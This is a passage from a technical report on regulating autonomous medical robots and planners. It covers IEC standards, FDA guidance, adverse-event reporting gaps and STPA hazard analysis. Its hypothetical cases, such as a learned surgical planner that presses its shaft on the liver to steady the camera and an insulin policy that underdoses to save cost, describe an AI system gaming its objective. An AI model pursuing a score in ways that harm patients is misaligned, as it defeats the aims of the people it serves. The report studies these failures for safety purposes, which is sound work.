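If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second, a person takes 0.7 seconds to react and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to stop, the instrument travels 16 millimetres before stopping. Halving the robot's stopping time would save only 1 millimetre. The person's reaction time starts only when they recognise that something is wrong. They can see immediately that an arm jerking sideways because of a broken motor is wrong, but a harmful plan may look like competent surgery until the instrument cuts the patient.

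IEC has amended the standard once (IEC, 2023) and now lists it for revision. The committee could use the revision to add requirements for planning.

### Rehabilitation robots

IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that physically interact with patients to restore, assess or compensate for movement, such as powered exoskeletons that help people walk after a stroke. Unlike the surgical standard, it kept the term "medical robot". Both standards build on IEC 60601-1, and this one adds requirements for equipment that holds and moves part of a patient's body.

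An exoskeleton's planner could stay within every limit on force and speed and still choose a plan that is bad for the patient. If its objective is walking speed, it might have the exoskeleton do more of the work, so the patient walks faster during each session but gets too little exercise to regain strength. A physical safety test of the exoskeleton would not reveal this, but a therapist could discover it by measuring how well the patient walks without the machine.

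### Generating, selecting and executing options

The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017) deals with autonomy more directly. It defines autonomy as carrying out intended tasks without human intervention, based on the device's current state and what it senses. An unanticipated solution fits this definition because it still carries out an intended task.

The working group at first thought autonomy would distinguish medical robots from other equipment, but then found that many existing devices already had some autonomy. Its six worked examples therefore include an automated external defibrillator and image-guided radiotherapy, as well as an exoskeleton and a robot that reshapes bone.

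The technical report divides a device's work into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and executing it. The table applies this division to the anaesthesia pump, with examples on the right of questions its manufacturer would need to ask.

| Function | What the pump does | Question for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the sedation score | Could the score look normal while the patient is awake? |
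| Generate | Produces possible sequences of drug rates | Which dangerous combinations could it produce? |
| Select | Picks the sequence with the lowest cost | What does the cost leave out? |
| Execute | Sets the rate of each channel | Could the anaesthetist intervene in time? |

IEC arranges its main advice by subject, not by these four functions. It advises manufacturers to define the intended use, identify the characteristics that affect safety, and then work through the hierarchy of risk controls. For highly autonomous devices, the advice also covers the operator's awareness of the situation, reaction time, and ability to detect the device's malfunctions or errors. An anaesthetist might not detect a malfunction or error in the pump, since it has not malfunctioned and its display shows its target score.

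Treating the functions separately describes a device better than a single level of autonomy does. If either a person or the machine performs each function, there are 16 arrangements, compared with six levels of surgical autonomy. But this division does not show how many options the machine can generate. A pump that generates three possible rates and one that generates 10²⁵ possible plans both count as generating their own options.

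The technical report contains only recommendations, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. The working group concluded that IEC 60601, ISO 14971 and the standards for usability and software gave appropriate general requirements. But it acknowledged that equipment standards "do not fully address" more autonomous operation, and it judged the field too new and fast-moving for general standardisation. The report predates SRT-H by eight years, and the committee intends to leave it unchanged until its IEC stability date of 2028.

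### The FDA's draft guidance

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit before they sell a robotically assisted surgical device. The 50-page draft covers system stability, the delay between command and movement, and control of the instruments' position, as Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It also covers visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. FDA guidance is advisory, so a company can take a different approach if it meets the legal requirements.

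The draft does not cover autonomous robots. It applies to remote-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* by Medmarc, a company that insures device makers. The surgeon's console must be in the same operating room as the patient. Some of the draft's recommendations may still be relevant to autonomous robots, but the FDA leaves companies to work out which ones.

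It is hard to tell whether the draft covers robots that plan under supervision. The TSolution One mills bone while a surgeon watches, but nobody steers it from a console. If a company added one learned function, such as tying a knot, to a robot that the surgeon otherwise controls by hand, it would need to ask the FDA whether the draft still applied to the whole robot, to everything except the new function, or to none of it.

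The responses to the draft mostly concerned other matters. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the agency to limit its cybersecurity requirements, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and address questions about animal tests and simulation. The agency's answer on simulation could affect planners, which can exploit a simulator's errors. The Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), which represents device companies, wanted the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service's headline for AdvaMed's letter of 23 November.

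The FDA intends to finish the guidance soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists it among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

For an autonomous robot, the FDA's rules on device classes may matter more than the draft, because the rules are binding. Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class. Makers of moderate-risk devices often need to show only that a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective. In her slides, Agler suggests reducing the new risks through studies of human users, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. These all collect evidence, which might persuade a manufacturer to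 change the objective or restrict the planner's actions, but her list includes neither change.

### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA addressed autonomy separately at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience with such robots, to help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc's preview of the agenda listed terminology, technical considerations and future policy, including policy for robots still in development.

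RAPS reports that the workshop discussion focused on the safety and promise of autonomous and remote-controlled robots. It describes their autonomous capabilities as "accelerated by developments in multiple fields". That is a reason for the FDA to act, but it gives manufacturers no method for analysing a robot's plan, and a workshop cannot impose requirements.

Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, has announced up to $175.3 million in funding over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The companies that build these robots may have to plan their safety tests before the FDA has decided what to ask for.

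### Should robot standards cover planning?

IEC had good reason to leave planning largely to ISO 14971. Detailed rules from 2017 would probably have been designed for a hand-written planner like STAR's and would have fitted SRT-H's two trained policies badly, whereas ISO 14971 applies to both kinds of planner. Surgical robots also do such different work that a single limit could be useless, since a force too weak to mill bone could tear the bowel.

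Including a specific test of planning in a standard could even make patients less safe. A robot that passed would be presumed to have acceptable risk, although the test might cover only a few kinds of plan. Manufacturers might then stop looking for other kinds. AdvaMed's preference for risk-based guidance is consistent with this argument, though its members would also bear the cost of more prescriptive rules.

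The IEC 60601 family exists partly because general risk management is not enough. For example, the standard limits how much current may leak into a patient, and a laboratory checks that the device meets the limit. For planning, however, the manufacturer decides for itself what to look for, how long to look and what to accept.

A standard for planners could also remain applicable as the technology changes rapidly. IEC 60601-1-10 dates from 2007 and still applies to modern neural networks, because it regulates how a manufacturer develops a controller and leaves the choice of algorithm open. A standard for planners could likewise require the manufacturer to state the planner's objective, list every command the planner can issue, and report how many simulated patients were used to search for harmful plans.

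These requirements would let an inspector see whether a manufacturer had searched 1,000 simulated operations or a million, which ISO 14971 does not require manufacturers to report. They would not prove that a robot was safe, because a company could satisfy them with a poor objective or an unrealistic simulator. The revision of IEC 80601-2-77 is the most practical place to add such requirements for surgery, since that standard already covers surgical robots that plan.

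## What do FDA adverse event records show, and what do they miss?

Until a standard requires manufacturers to search for harmful plans, some of those plans may be discovered only when they hurt a patient. In the United States, a report of the injury should reach MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Several teams have analysed MAUDE reports on surgical robots and machine learning devices, and no team describes a confirmed case of a device inventing a harmful plan. How reassuring that is depends on which events people have to report and how much information the reports contain about the cause.

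### Who must report, and what

Manufacturers have the widest reporting duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires them to tell the FDA within 30 calendar days if one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. If an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, the deadline is five working days. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days but need not report malfunctions. Doctors' offices are exempt, and patients can report voluntarily.

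The table applies these rules to the hypothetical anaesthesia pump.

| What happens | Manufacturer's duty | Hospital's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The pump contributes to a patient's death | Report to the FDA | Report to the FDA and the manufacturer |
| The pump contributes to a serious injury | Report to the FDA | Report to the manufacturer |
| A valve sticks, and the anaesthetist steps in before serious harm | Report to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm | None |
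| The planner gives relaxant with too little sedative, and the anaesthetist steps in before serious harm | Depends on whether this is a malfunction | None |

Deaths and serious injuries are reportable even if nothing in the pump broke, because the definition of "caused or contributed" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024) includes "improper or inadequate design" and user error as well as failures. But an injury is serious only if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A patient who lay awake and paralysed through an operation might have nightmares for years without any physical damage, and a manufacturer could argue that this is not a serious injury.

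Whether a near miss must be reported depends on the definition of "malfunction". The regulation defines it as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and it ties intended performance to the use for which the company labels or markets the device. If the label says that the pump keeps patients unconscious, a pump that leaves a patient awake has not performed as intended, whatever the sedation score was. On that reading, the manufacturer should report the event. But an engineer who tests the pump against its technical specification will find nothing wrong with it, and may never check what the label says. The FDA's separate rule on postmarket surveillance defines device failure in much the same way, so it leaves the same room for disagreement.

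FDA guidance quoted by RAPS also lets manufacturers leave an event out of MAUDE if they decide it was solely the result of user error, as long as there was no other performance issue and no device-related death or serious injury. They should keep the supporting information in their complaint files.

### How a manufacturer would code a harmful plan

Reports carry codes so that regulators can count similar events without reading every description. The FDA uses seven lists of codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), including lists for the problem with the device, the effect on the patient and the results of the manufacturer's investigation. IMDRF (2026) expects every report to include at least one code from each list.

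An invented plan fits badly into the list of device problems, which IMDRF describes as covering malfunction, deterioration of function and failure. In its guide, IMDRF instructs reporters not to code a device's normal function. For example, a pump alarm that sounds because the drug has run out is not a problem. This is sensible for alarms, since the database would otherwise fill up with reports of devices that had worked. But a planner is also functioning normally when it picks the plan that scores best on its objective function.

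In one of IMDRF's worked examples, a collapsed patient died after an automated defibrillator classified each heart signal as unsuitable for a shock. The manufacturer reviewed the event data and found that the defibrillator had performed as expected. IMDRF's recommended codes include "No Apparent Adverse Event", "Device Problem Excluded" and "Death not related to reported adverse event". These codes are right if the signals really were unsuitable. But if a patient died while on the anaesthesia pump and its manufacturer reviewed the log in the same way, the manufacturer would find a sedation score of 50 throughout and might choose the same codes. A researcher looking for dangerous devices would then probably skip the report.

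Some existing codes could still apply. An investigator who examined the cost formula could choose "Cause Traced to Device Design". IMDRF also has codes for problems with the training or validation of AI, which it illustrates with software that missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old because its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. If nothing else fits, a reporter can select "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available". But somebody has to suspect the planner's objective before choosing the design code, and that code is vague. IMDRF also assigns it to a catheter that was not durable enough for repeated use, so a search for the code would return reports of weak catheters along with reports of planners that had the wrong objective.

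### Reports about surgical robots

The largest of these analyses, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), covers surgical robots, which mostly do not plan. The researchers wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013, extract details from the written descriptions and classify them, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures over the same period.

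| Type of malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 2.6% |

The "unintended operation" category includes both instruments that moved without a command and instruments that would not work at all. The da Vinci, which dominated this kind of surgery, follows the surgeon's hands, so an uncommanded movement was a fault rather than the output of a planner. These reports therefore can't show how often planners cause harm.

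An FDA adverse event report may contain little about what caused the event. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. The reporters attributed 43 of the deaths to the inherent risks and complications of surgery, and 27 reports gave too little information to assign a cause. At least 64 of the patients died after the procedure, from causes such as infection or heavy bleeding. If a future robot chose a poor place to cut and the patient bled to death two days later, a reporter could naturally describe the death as a "complication of surgery", and nobody might think to check the robot's plan.

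Many events also go unreported. Malfunctions reported in MAUDE amount to 0.46% of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in 3% on average. The gap is wider for injuries and deaths, which amount to 0.08% of procedures in MAUDE, while published studies found complications in at least 2%. This second comparison overstates the underreporting, because many complications have nothing to do with the robot.

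Reporting habits also change, and a company that starts reporting conscientiously can make its product look as though it has become more dangerous. The annual number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of procedures rose 10-fold. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of a late jump in reports of broken instruments came from a 2012 change in how the manufacturer reported broken cables and from publicity about robot safety in 2013.

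### Reports about machine learning devices

The FDA's records don't reliably identify which devices use machine learning, so researchers have to compile a list of devices and search MAUDE for them. One such search, covering January 2015 to October 2021, began with 508 candidate devices and found 266 reports about 25 devices whose makers or FDA documents confirmed that they used machine learning.

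Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 of the 266 reports, or 82%, and errors by the algorithm for only 25. In 203 of the 218, the device had failed to capture any data, usually because of a mechanical fault. Only 15 concerned data that was present but poor. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. The 82% therefore mainly reflects mechanical faults in X-ray machines, and is weak support for spending money on better data rather than on a search for strange plans.

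Radiotherapy planning software is more relevant because it chooses from an enormous range of plans. It accounted for 13 of the reports. The five that described harm to patients point to a wrong setting, target or position. In one, an incorrectly defined calibration curve led to seven patients receiving too much radiation. None of the five describes software that met its dose goals in a harmful way. However, hospital staff review each plan and would normally reject such a plan before treatment, and a rejected plan does not necessarily lead to a report.

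A few reports describe harm from devices that worked as specified. In one, a surgical screw broke through the side of a patient's vertebra during computer-guided surgery, and the manufacturer said the system was within its specifications. In five others, people having heart attacks used a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. Their rhythm may well have been normal, since the monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. One person put off going to hospital because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error. The monitor had no planner, but these cases are much like that of the anaesthesia pump, in which a device does a narrow job correctly while the patient comes to harm. The label "use error" would hide that resemblance.

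*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from 2010 to 2023. Its dataset, drawn from about 950 AI devices, contains 823 devices and 943 reports. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. These products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how often people use each device.

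The reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Even the broadest categories, such as death and injury, can be wrong. The dataset contained two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, and the text of both reports indicated that the death was unrelated to the device. In another report, a heart scan analysis missed a serious problem. The manufacturer recorded an injury but traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

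Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports to assess more directly whether AI had contributed to the reported problems. They judged that 25.2% were possibly related to AI and that 34.5% contained too little information to tell.

Some problems can't be detected from a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy, so the error is visible only across the group. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a cost-saving insulin policy whose slightly low doses would be just as hard to spot from a single patient.

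### The report about insulin dosing

Of the 266 reports, the one that comes closest to describing a harmful plan concerns software that calculates insulin doses for hospital patients. An anonymous person reported voluntarily that it was lowering high blood sugar too aggressively. According to the report, patients' blood sugar was changing twice as fast as at other hospitals, and the software was aiming for falls of more than 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) an hour. The reporter alleged that the rapid changes had disturbed patients' metabolism and heart rhythms, that some had needed breathing tubes, and that one had died. The report gave no details of individual cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events.

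The speed matters because the body needs time to adjust. At 200 mg/dL an hour, a patient who starts at 500 reaches 100 in two hours. At half that speed it takes four hours, which gives staff more time to notice and correct a problem.

If the events happened, there are at least three possible explanations. The software's model might have been wrong, so that it misjudged how strongly patients would respond to insulin and recommended more than it needed to reach its target. The software might have met its target exactly, but someone had set a target that allowed blood sugar to fall too fast. Or the staff might have entered wrong readings or given doses other than those recommended. The report does not include the target, the recommended doses or the readings, so nobody can tell which explanation is correct. It also can't establish that the software caused the harm, because patients with very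 high blood sugar are often gravely ill already, and the hospital may have treated sicker people than the hospitals in the comparison.

Even if the second explanation is correct, the designers may have anticipated the solution. They might have known that the software would lower blood sugar quickly and mistakenly thought this would benefit patients. It is also not known whether the software was a planner, since it may have applied a dosing formula. To count the case as an invented plan, an investigator would need the software's objective, its logged predictions, and evidence that its designers had not expected it to behave that way.

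### What recalls add

Recalls offer a check on MAUDE because a recall shows that a manufacturer has found something it needs to correct. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024 in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. They also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

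Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. Seven others appeared only in the European notices, and 22 had no match in either source. The matching may have missed some reports because it relied on company and product names. Manufacturers may also have found some faults in their own tests before anyone was harmed. Still, someone watching only MAUDE would have had no warning about roughly two-thirds of the recalled devices.

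In Ren and colleagues' figures, the code "No Apparent Adverse Event" appeared in records for nine devices, and manufacturers had recalled four of them. The numbers are tiny, and the recalls may have concerned other faults, but the code does not establish that a device is safe.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use exposes common faults quickly. A plan that a device chooses once in many thousands of treatments would usually take longer to appear.

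The causes that manufacturers give for recalls are too broad to show that a planner's objective was bad. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) reports 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. The recorded root cause was software design in 42% of them, compared with 7% of recalls for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Most of that difference arises because every AI device contains software; among recalls of software-related devices, the share was 32%. "Software design" could cover a cost formula that omits muscle relaxant or a screen that shows the wrong patient's scan. A further 23% of the AI recalls were still under investigation.

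### How many reports should a harmful plan produce?

Suppose that a robot's planner chooses a harmful plan once in 20,000 procedures, and that one such event in ten leads to a report. These figures are invented. After 100,000 procedures:

expected reports = 100,000 × (1/20,000) × (1/10) = 0.5

By then the robot would have harmed five patients on average. If the events are independent, the probability that MAUDE contains no reports of them is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

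The result depends heavily on the share of events that people report. Nobody knows that share for harmful plans, but comparisons by Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest a range. MAUDE contained roughly one in six of the malfunctions expected from hospital studies, and one in 25 of the complications.

| Share of events reported | Expected reports in 100,000 procedures | Probability of no reports |
|---|---|---|
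| All | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 25 | 0.2 | 82% |

A report also needs enough detail for somebody to recognise the problem. If 34.5% of reports lack that detail, as Handley and colleagues found, and one harm in ten is reported, the expected number of useful reports falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the chance of having none rises to 72%. For a 95% chance of even one report of any quality, surgeons would have to perform about 600,000 procedures, in which the robot would harm about 30 patients.

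The true share could be lower still for a planner. People report events that they connect with a device, and a broken instrument inside a patient is hard to overlook. The British regulator, the MHRA, warns in its guidance that incidents involving medical software may not be obvious and that indirect harm is the most likely result, according to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*. A planner that moves a scalpel can do direct harm, but if a planner gave too little insulin, the slow effects would be easier to miss.

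If one event in ten is reported, the absence of reports after 100,000 procedures is good evidence only against a harm rate above about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, we would expect three reports and have only a 5% chance of seeing none. If an analyst initially thinks the planner is equally likely to have the 1-in-20,000 flaw or no flaw, seeing no reports should lower the probability of the flaw from 50% to 38%, which is hardly enough to justify relaxing a safety limit.

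For learned planners, even this overstates the evidence, because there have been so few procedures. The robots that plan most freely have operated on animals and organs outside the body, and injuries to those do not produce MAUDE reports. An empty record is more informative about planners that have treated patients for years, such as radiotherapy software and insulin controllers. If one of these planners often caused sudden, obvious injuries, somebody would probably have reported a recognisable case by now. But most insulin controllers use hand-written models and a narrow range of doses, so their record would not apply to a learned policy in the same pump.

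The lack of confirmed cases is also partly due to how people have searched. The teams sorted reports into categories such as broken parts, algorithm errors and use errors, but no team had a category for devices that met their objective and still hurt someone. MAUDE could already contain a report of a harmful plan that a team put in one of the other categories.

### Proposals to change reporting

Adding a code would be the easiest reform. IMDRF invites requests for new terms, and IMDRF (2026) accepted 128 of the 380 changes requested for this year's update. A code for "device met its objective but contributed to harm" would let researchers find such cases without reading thousands of descriptions. It would not help if investigators never examined the objective, and a longer list makes two people more likely to code the same event differently. IMDRF's guide suggests requesting a code when reporters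 regularly find that none is available, which may never happen with a rare kind of event.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report more than individual events. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell the FDA about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. It would also check whether the device treats similar patients alike. If the makers of 950 devices all had something to report every quarter, the FDA would have 3,800 updates to read each year, compared with an average of about 67 event reports a year in Babic and colleagues' data. They acknowledge that it is unclear how large a change must be to count as significant, and they advise companies to report too much rather than too little, which would give the FDA even more to read.

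Quarterly updates would be good at showing when a device had moved to a new type of patient. Like monitoring for drift, though, they would miss a shortcut present from the start. Comparing two similar patients could expose a planner that gave one of them a strange plan, but not a planner that gave both the same harmful plan.

They also suggest having someone independent investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That might have kept the two mistaken deaths out of the glucose monitor's record, and an investigator with access to the software could ask what its objective left out. But a thorough investigation can easily take longer than the 30 days manufacturers now have to report, and a late warning may lead to more deaths than a warning with the wrong code. The FDA could avoid the delay by accepting a preliminary report and adding the investigator's findings later,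 since the present rules already provide for supplemental reports.

Better records from the device itself would address the biggest gap in the insulin case. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend improved logging of incidents during robotic surgery. Hospitals could go further and have software compare every patient's outcome with the planner's prediction, so that finding a problem no longer depended on someone suspecting it. Such a system would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of operations, 100,000 procedures would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the five real cases in the example above. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person about six months. That seems manageable for a surgical robot, but an insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes would need a far lower rate of false alarms. Like acceptance criteria, the comparison would need an outcome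 that isn't part of the planner's own score.

The FDA could require manufacturers to attach the relevant log and a statement of the objective to any report of a death or serious injury involving a planner. Outside researchers might still not see them, because the FDA deletes trade secrets before it releases a report, and a company may well consider the formula for its objective a trade secret. The agency could instead review the formula and publish only whether the device had met its objective when the patient was harmed.

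## Does analysing control actions find what failure lists miss?

Adverse event reports can reveal a harmful plan only after it has hurt somebody, so manufacturers need a way to find such plans by analysis beforehand. FMEA is poorly suited to this because every row starts with something that fails. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts with the injuries people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method and co-wrote its handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

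One of their examples is close to an unanticipated solution. During a test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as he had been told to do. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, and the software was written to substitute a missile in a better position in such cases, so it fired a live one. No part of the aircraft had failed. Somebody had written the substitution rule, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about it.

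### The four steps of STPA

The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as an injured patient. They then list the states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. STPA analysts call such a state a hazard, but it is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation. The worked example below uses ISO's term. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting this list to about seven to ten entries and leaving out components and causes. The analysts negate each entry to get a safety constraint. For the anaesthesia pump, "the patient is awake and paralysed" becomes "the patient must not be paralysed while awake".

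The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which people or programs act as controllers, what they give commands to, and what information they get back. Each controller has a process model, which is its current understanding of what it controls. For a surgical planner, this might be an estimate of where the organs are.

The analysts then use four guide phrases to ask when each command would be unsafe. The controller might not give the command when it is needed. It might give the command when doing so is dangerous. It might give it too early, too late or in the wrong order. Or it might stop the command too soon or continue it too long. Every answer has to include a context, because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete", but this applies only to the ways a command can be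 unsafe. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, and any surprises from a planner are likely to involve contexts they missed.

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe control action. The controller might be broken, its algorithm might be flawed, another controller might have sent it a bad command, or its process model might be wrong. The analysts also consider how the equipment could fail to carry out a safe command. They can record anything a planner's objective leaves out as a flaw in its algorithm.

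When analysing control actions, the analyst describes a state and the commands that would be unsafe in it. One entry therefore covers every plan that reaches that state, including plans nobody has imagined, although someone still has to identify the state first.

### A hypothetical planner that leans on the liver

Suppose a robot helps a surgeon remove a gallbladder. The surgeon needs to see the duct that drains the gallbladder before cutting it, so the robot lifts the gallbladder with a grasper on the end of a long, thin shaft. A learned planner controls the grasper. Its objective is to keep the duct in the camera's view and as still as possible.

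The liver moves with every breath, and the duct moves with it. During training, the planner learns to brace the shaft against the liver, which steadies the view and raises its score. In a real patient, the pressure could tear the liver and make it bleed. The camera is pointing at the duct, so the surgeon may not see the shaft.

An FMEA team would go through the robot's parts and might produce these rows:

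| Part | How it fails | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grasper jaws | Lose their grip | The gallbladder drops and hides the duct |
| Joint motor | Keeps turning after the command ends | The grasper tears tissue |
| Joint position sensor | Reports the wrong angle | The shaft may press on the liver |
| Force sensor at the tip | Reads too low | The jaws crush the gallbladder |
| Camera | Freezes | The planner works from an old picture |
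| Image model | Mistakes another tube for the duct | The surgeon sees the wrong tube |

None of these rows covers the bracing. The jaws are holding, the motor has stopped on command, the sensors are accurate and the image model has found the right duct. The position sensor row does end in the same injury, so if the team responded to it by limiting the force on the shaft, that limit would also protect the patient from the planner. The team could also add a row for "planner chooses a harmful position", since software FMEA allows for programs that behave wrongly without breaking down, but an engineer couldn't tell from such a general row what to limit.

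With STPA, the loss is an injured patient. One hazardous situation is that the robot presses on an organ harder, or for longer, than the tissue can bear. In the control structure, the surgeon starts and stops the planner, and the planner sends "move" and "hold" commands to the arm. The arm returns its joint angles and the force at the grasper's tip, and the camera returns a picture. The guide phrases give the following results for "hold":

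| Guide phrase | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not hold the grasper still while the surgeon cuts the duct |
| Given | The planner holds the grasper still while any part of the instrument presses too hard on an organ |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner holds the grasper still only after the surgeon has started cutting |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner keeps holding after light pressure on an organ has lasted too long |

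The "given" row covers the bracing. Reversing that entry gives a safety constraint: the planner must not hold the grasper in position while any part of the instrument presses on the liver with more than F newtons. Engineers would have to find F by testing tissue. The constraint allows lighter contact because surgeons sometimes push the liver aside to reach the gallbladder.

One scenario behind this unsafe control action is a flawed objective. The score goes up when the picture is steady and doesn't go down when the shaft presses on the liver, so the planner can raise its score by pressing the shaft against the liver to steady the picture.

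In another scenario, feedback is missing. The only force sensor is at the tip, and the shaft is outside the camera's view, so neither the planner nor the surgeon can tell how hard the shaft is pressing on the liver. Adding liver pressure to the objective would not fix this alone, because the planner would have no measurement of it. The manufacturer would also need to fit a sensor along the shaft or estimate the force another way.

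### Where the analyst's foresight came in

The analyst could write the constraint without predicting that a planner would use the liver as a support, or working out the movements that would lead to it, but had to know that pressure can injure a liver. The analyst also had to write "any part of the instrument", because the bracing would have satisfied a constraint that mentioned only the tip.

The diagram gives little help with this. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical or geometric relationships, such as how close two components are. It shows commands and feedback, so nothing in it would lead an engineer to consider contact along the side of an instrument's shaft. A surgeon on the team might think of it, having seen instruments press on organs outside the camera's view.

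The example also makes STPA look easier than it is, because the analysis started from a known harmful plan. Real analysts would have to write the constraint without knowing about the bracing, and they might spend their time on other dangers.

### Testing the scenarios on a real robot

STPA is normally done only on paper, but in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested their scenarios on RAVEN II, an open-source research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. The team, which included Leveson, reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports from MAUDE and chose three hazards: the arms move unintentionally, the arms collide or come under stress, and the robot stops responding.

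The researchers worked out which commands would be unsafe in which states and what could cause those commands. They then used fault injection to simulate 45 scenarios, corrupting values at 25 places in the software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

Most of the 2,146 injections had no visible effect, or crashed the system before it had fully logged what happened. But in six scenarios, the arms moved to the wrong place or at the wrong speed, and the safety mechanisms did not prevent it. Sometimes the arms jumped violently enough to break the robot's cables. It was also common for the robot to fail to start or to stop responding, mostly because of faults in communication between the software and the hardware.

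The experiments exposed four gaps in RAVEN II's protection. Nothing monitored the start-up movements or the USB connections, no hardware checked for unsafe motor commands, and the safety processor received no feedback from the motors and brakes. The original specification called for that feedback, but the builders did not include it. An FMEA of the robot's parts could easily overlook this omission, because it lists the ways installed parts can fail.

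The study is weaker evidence about planners because RAVEN II follows a surgeon's hands and the researchers injected faults, whereas the bracing planner has no faults. They also did no FMEA for comparison, so the results can't show what one would have missed.

The word "unintended" in the hazards would also cause trouble. On a remote-controlled robot, the surgeon's hands show which movements are intended. The bracing planner sends the shaft exactly where its plan says, so an analyst might decide that no unintended movement had occurred. Leveson and Thomas later advised against using the word in a hazard.

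### STPA and FMEA side by side

Published comparisons of the two methods give mixed results. Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, compared them on TomoTherapy, a radiotherapy machine that treats a tumour from many directions. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, did so on a car's collision-avoidance system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had students analyse controllers for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

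| Comparison | STPA | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and Thomas | 99 unsafe control actions, 10 scenarios, 33 possible requirements | 74 failure modes, 30 potential causes |
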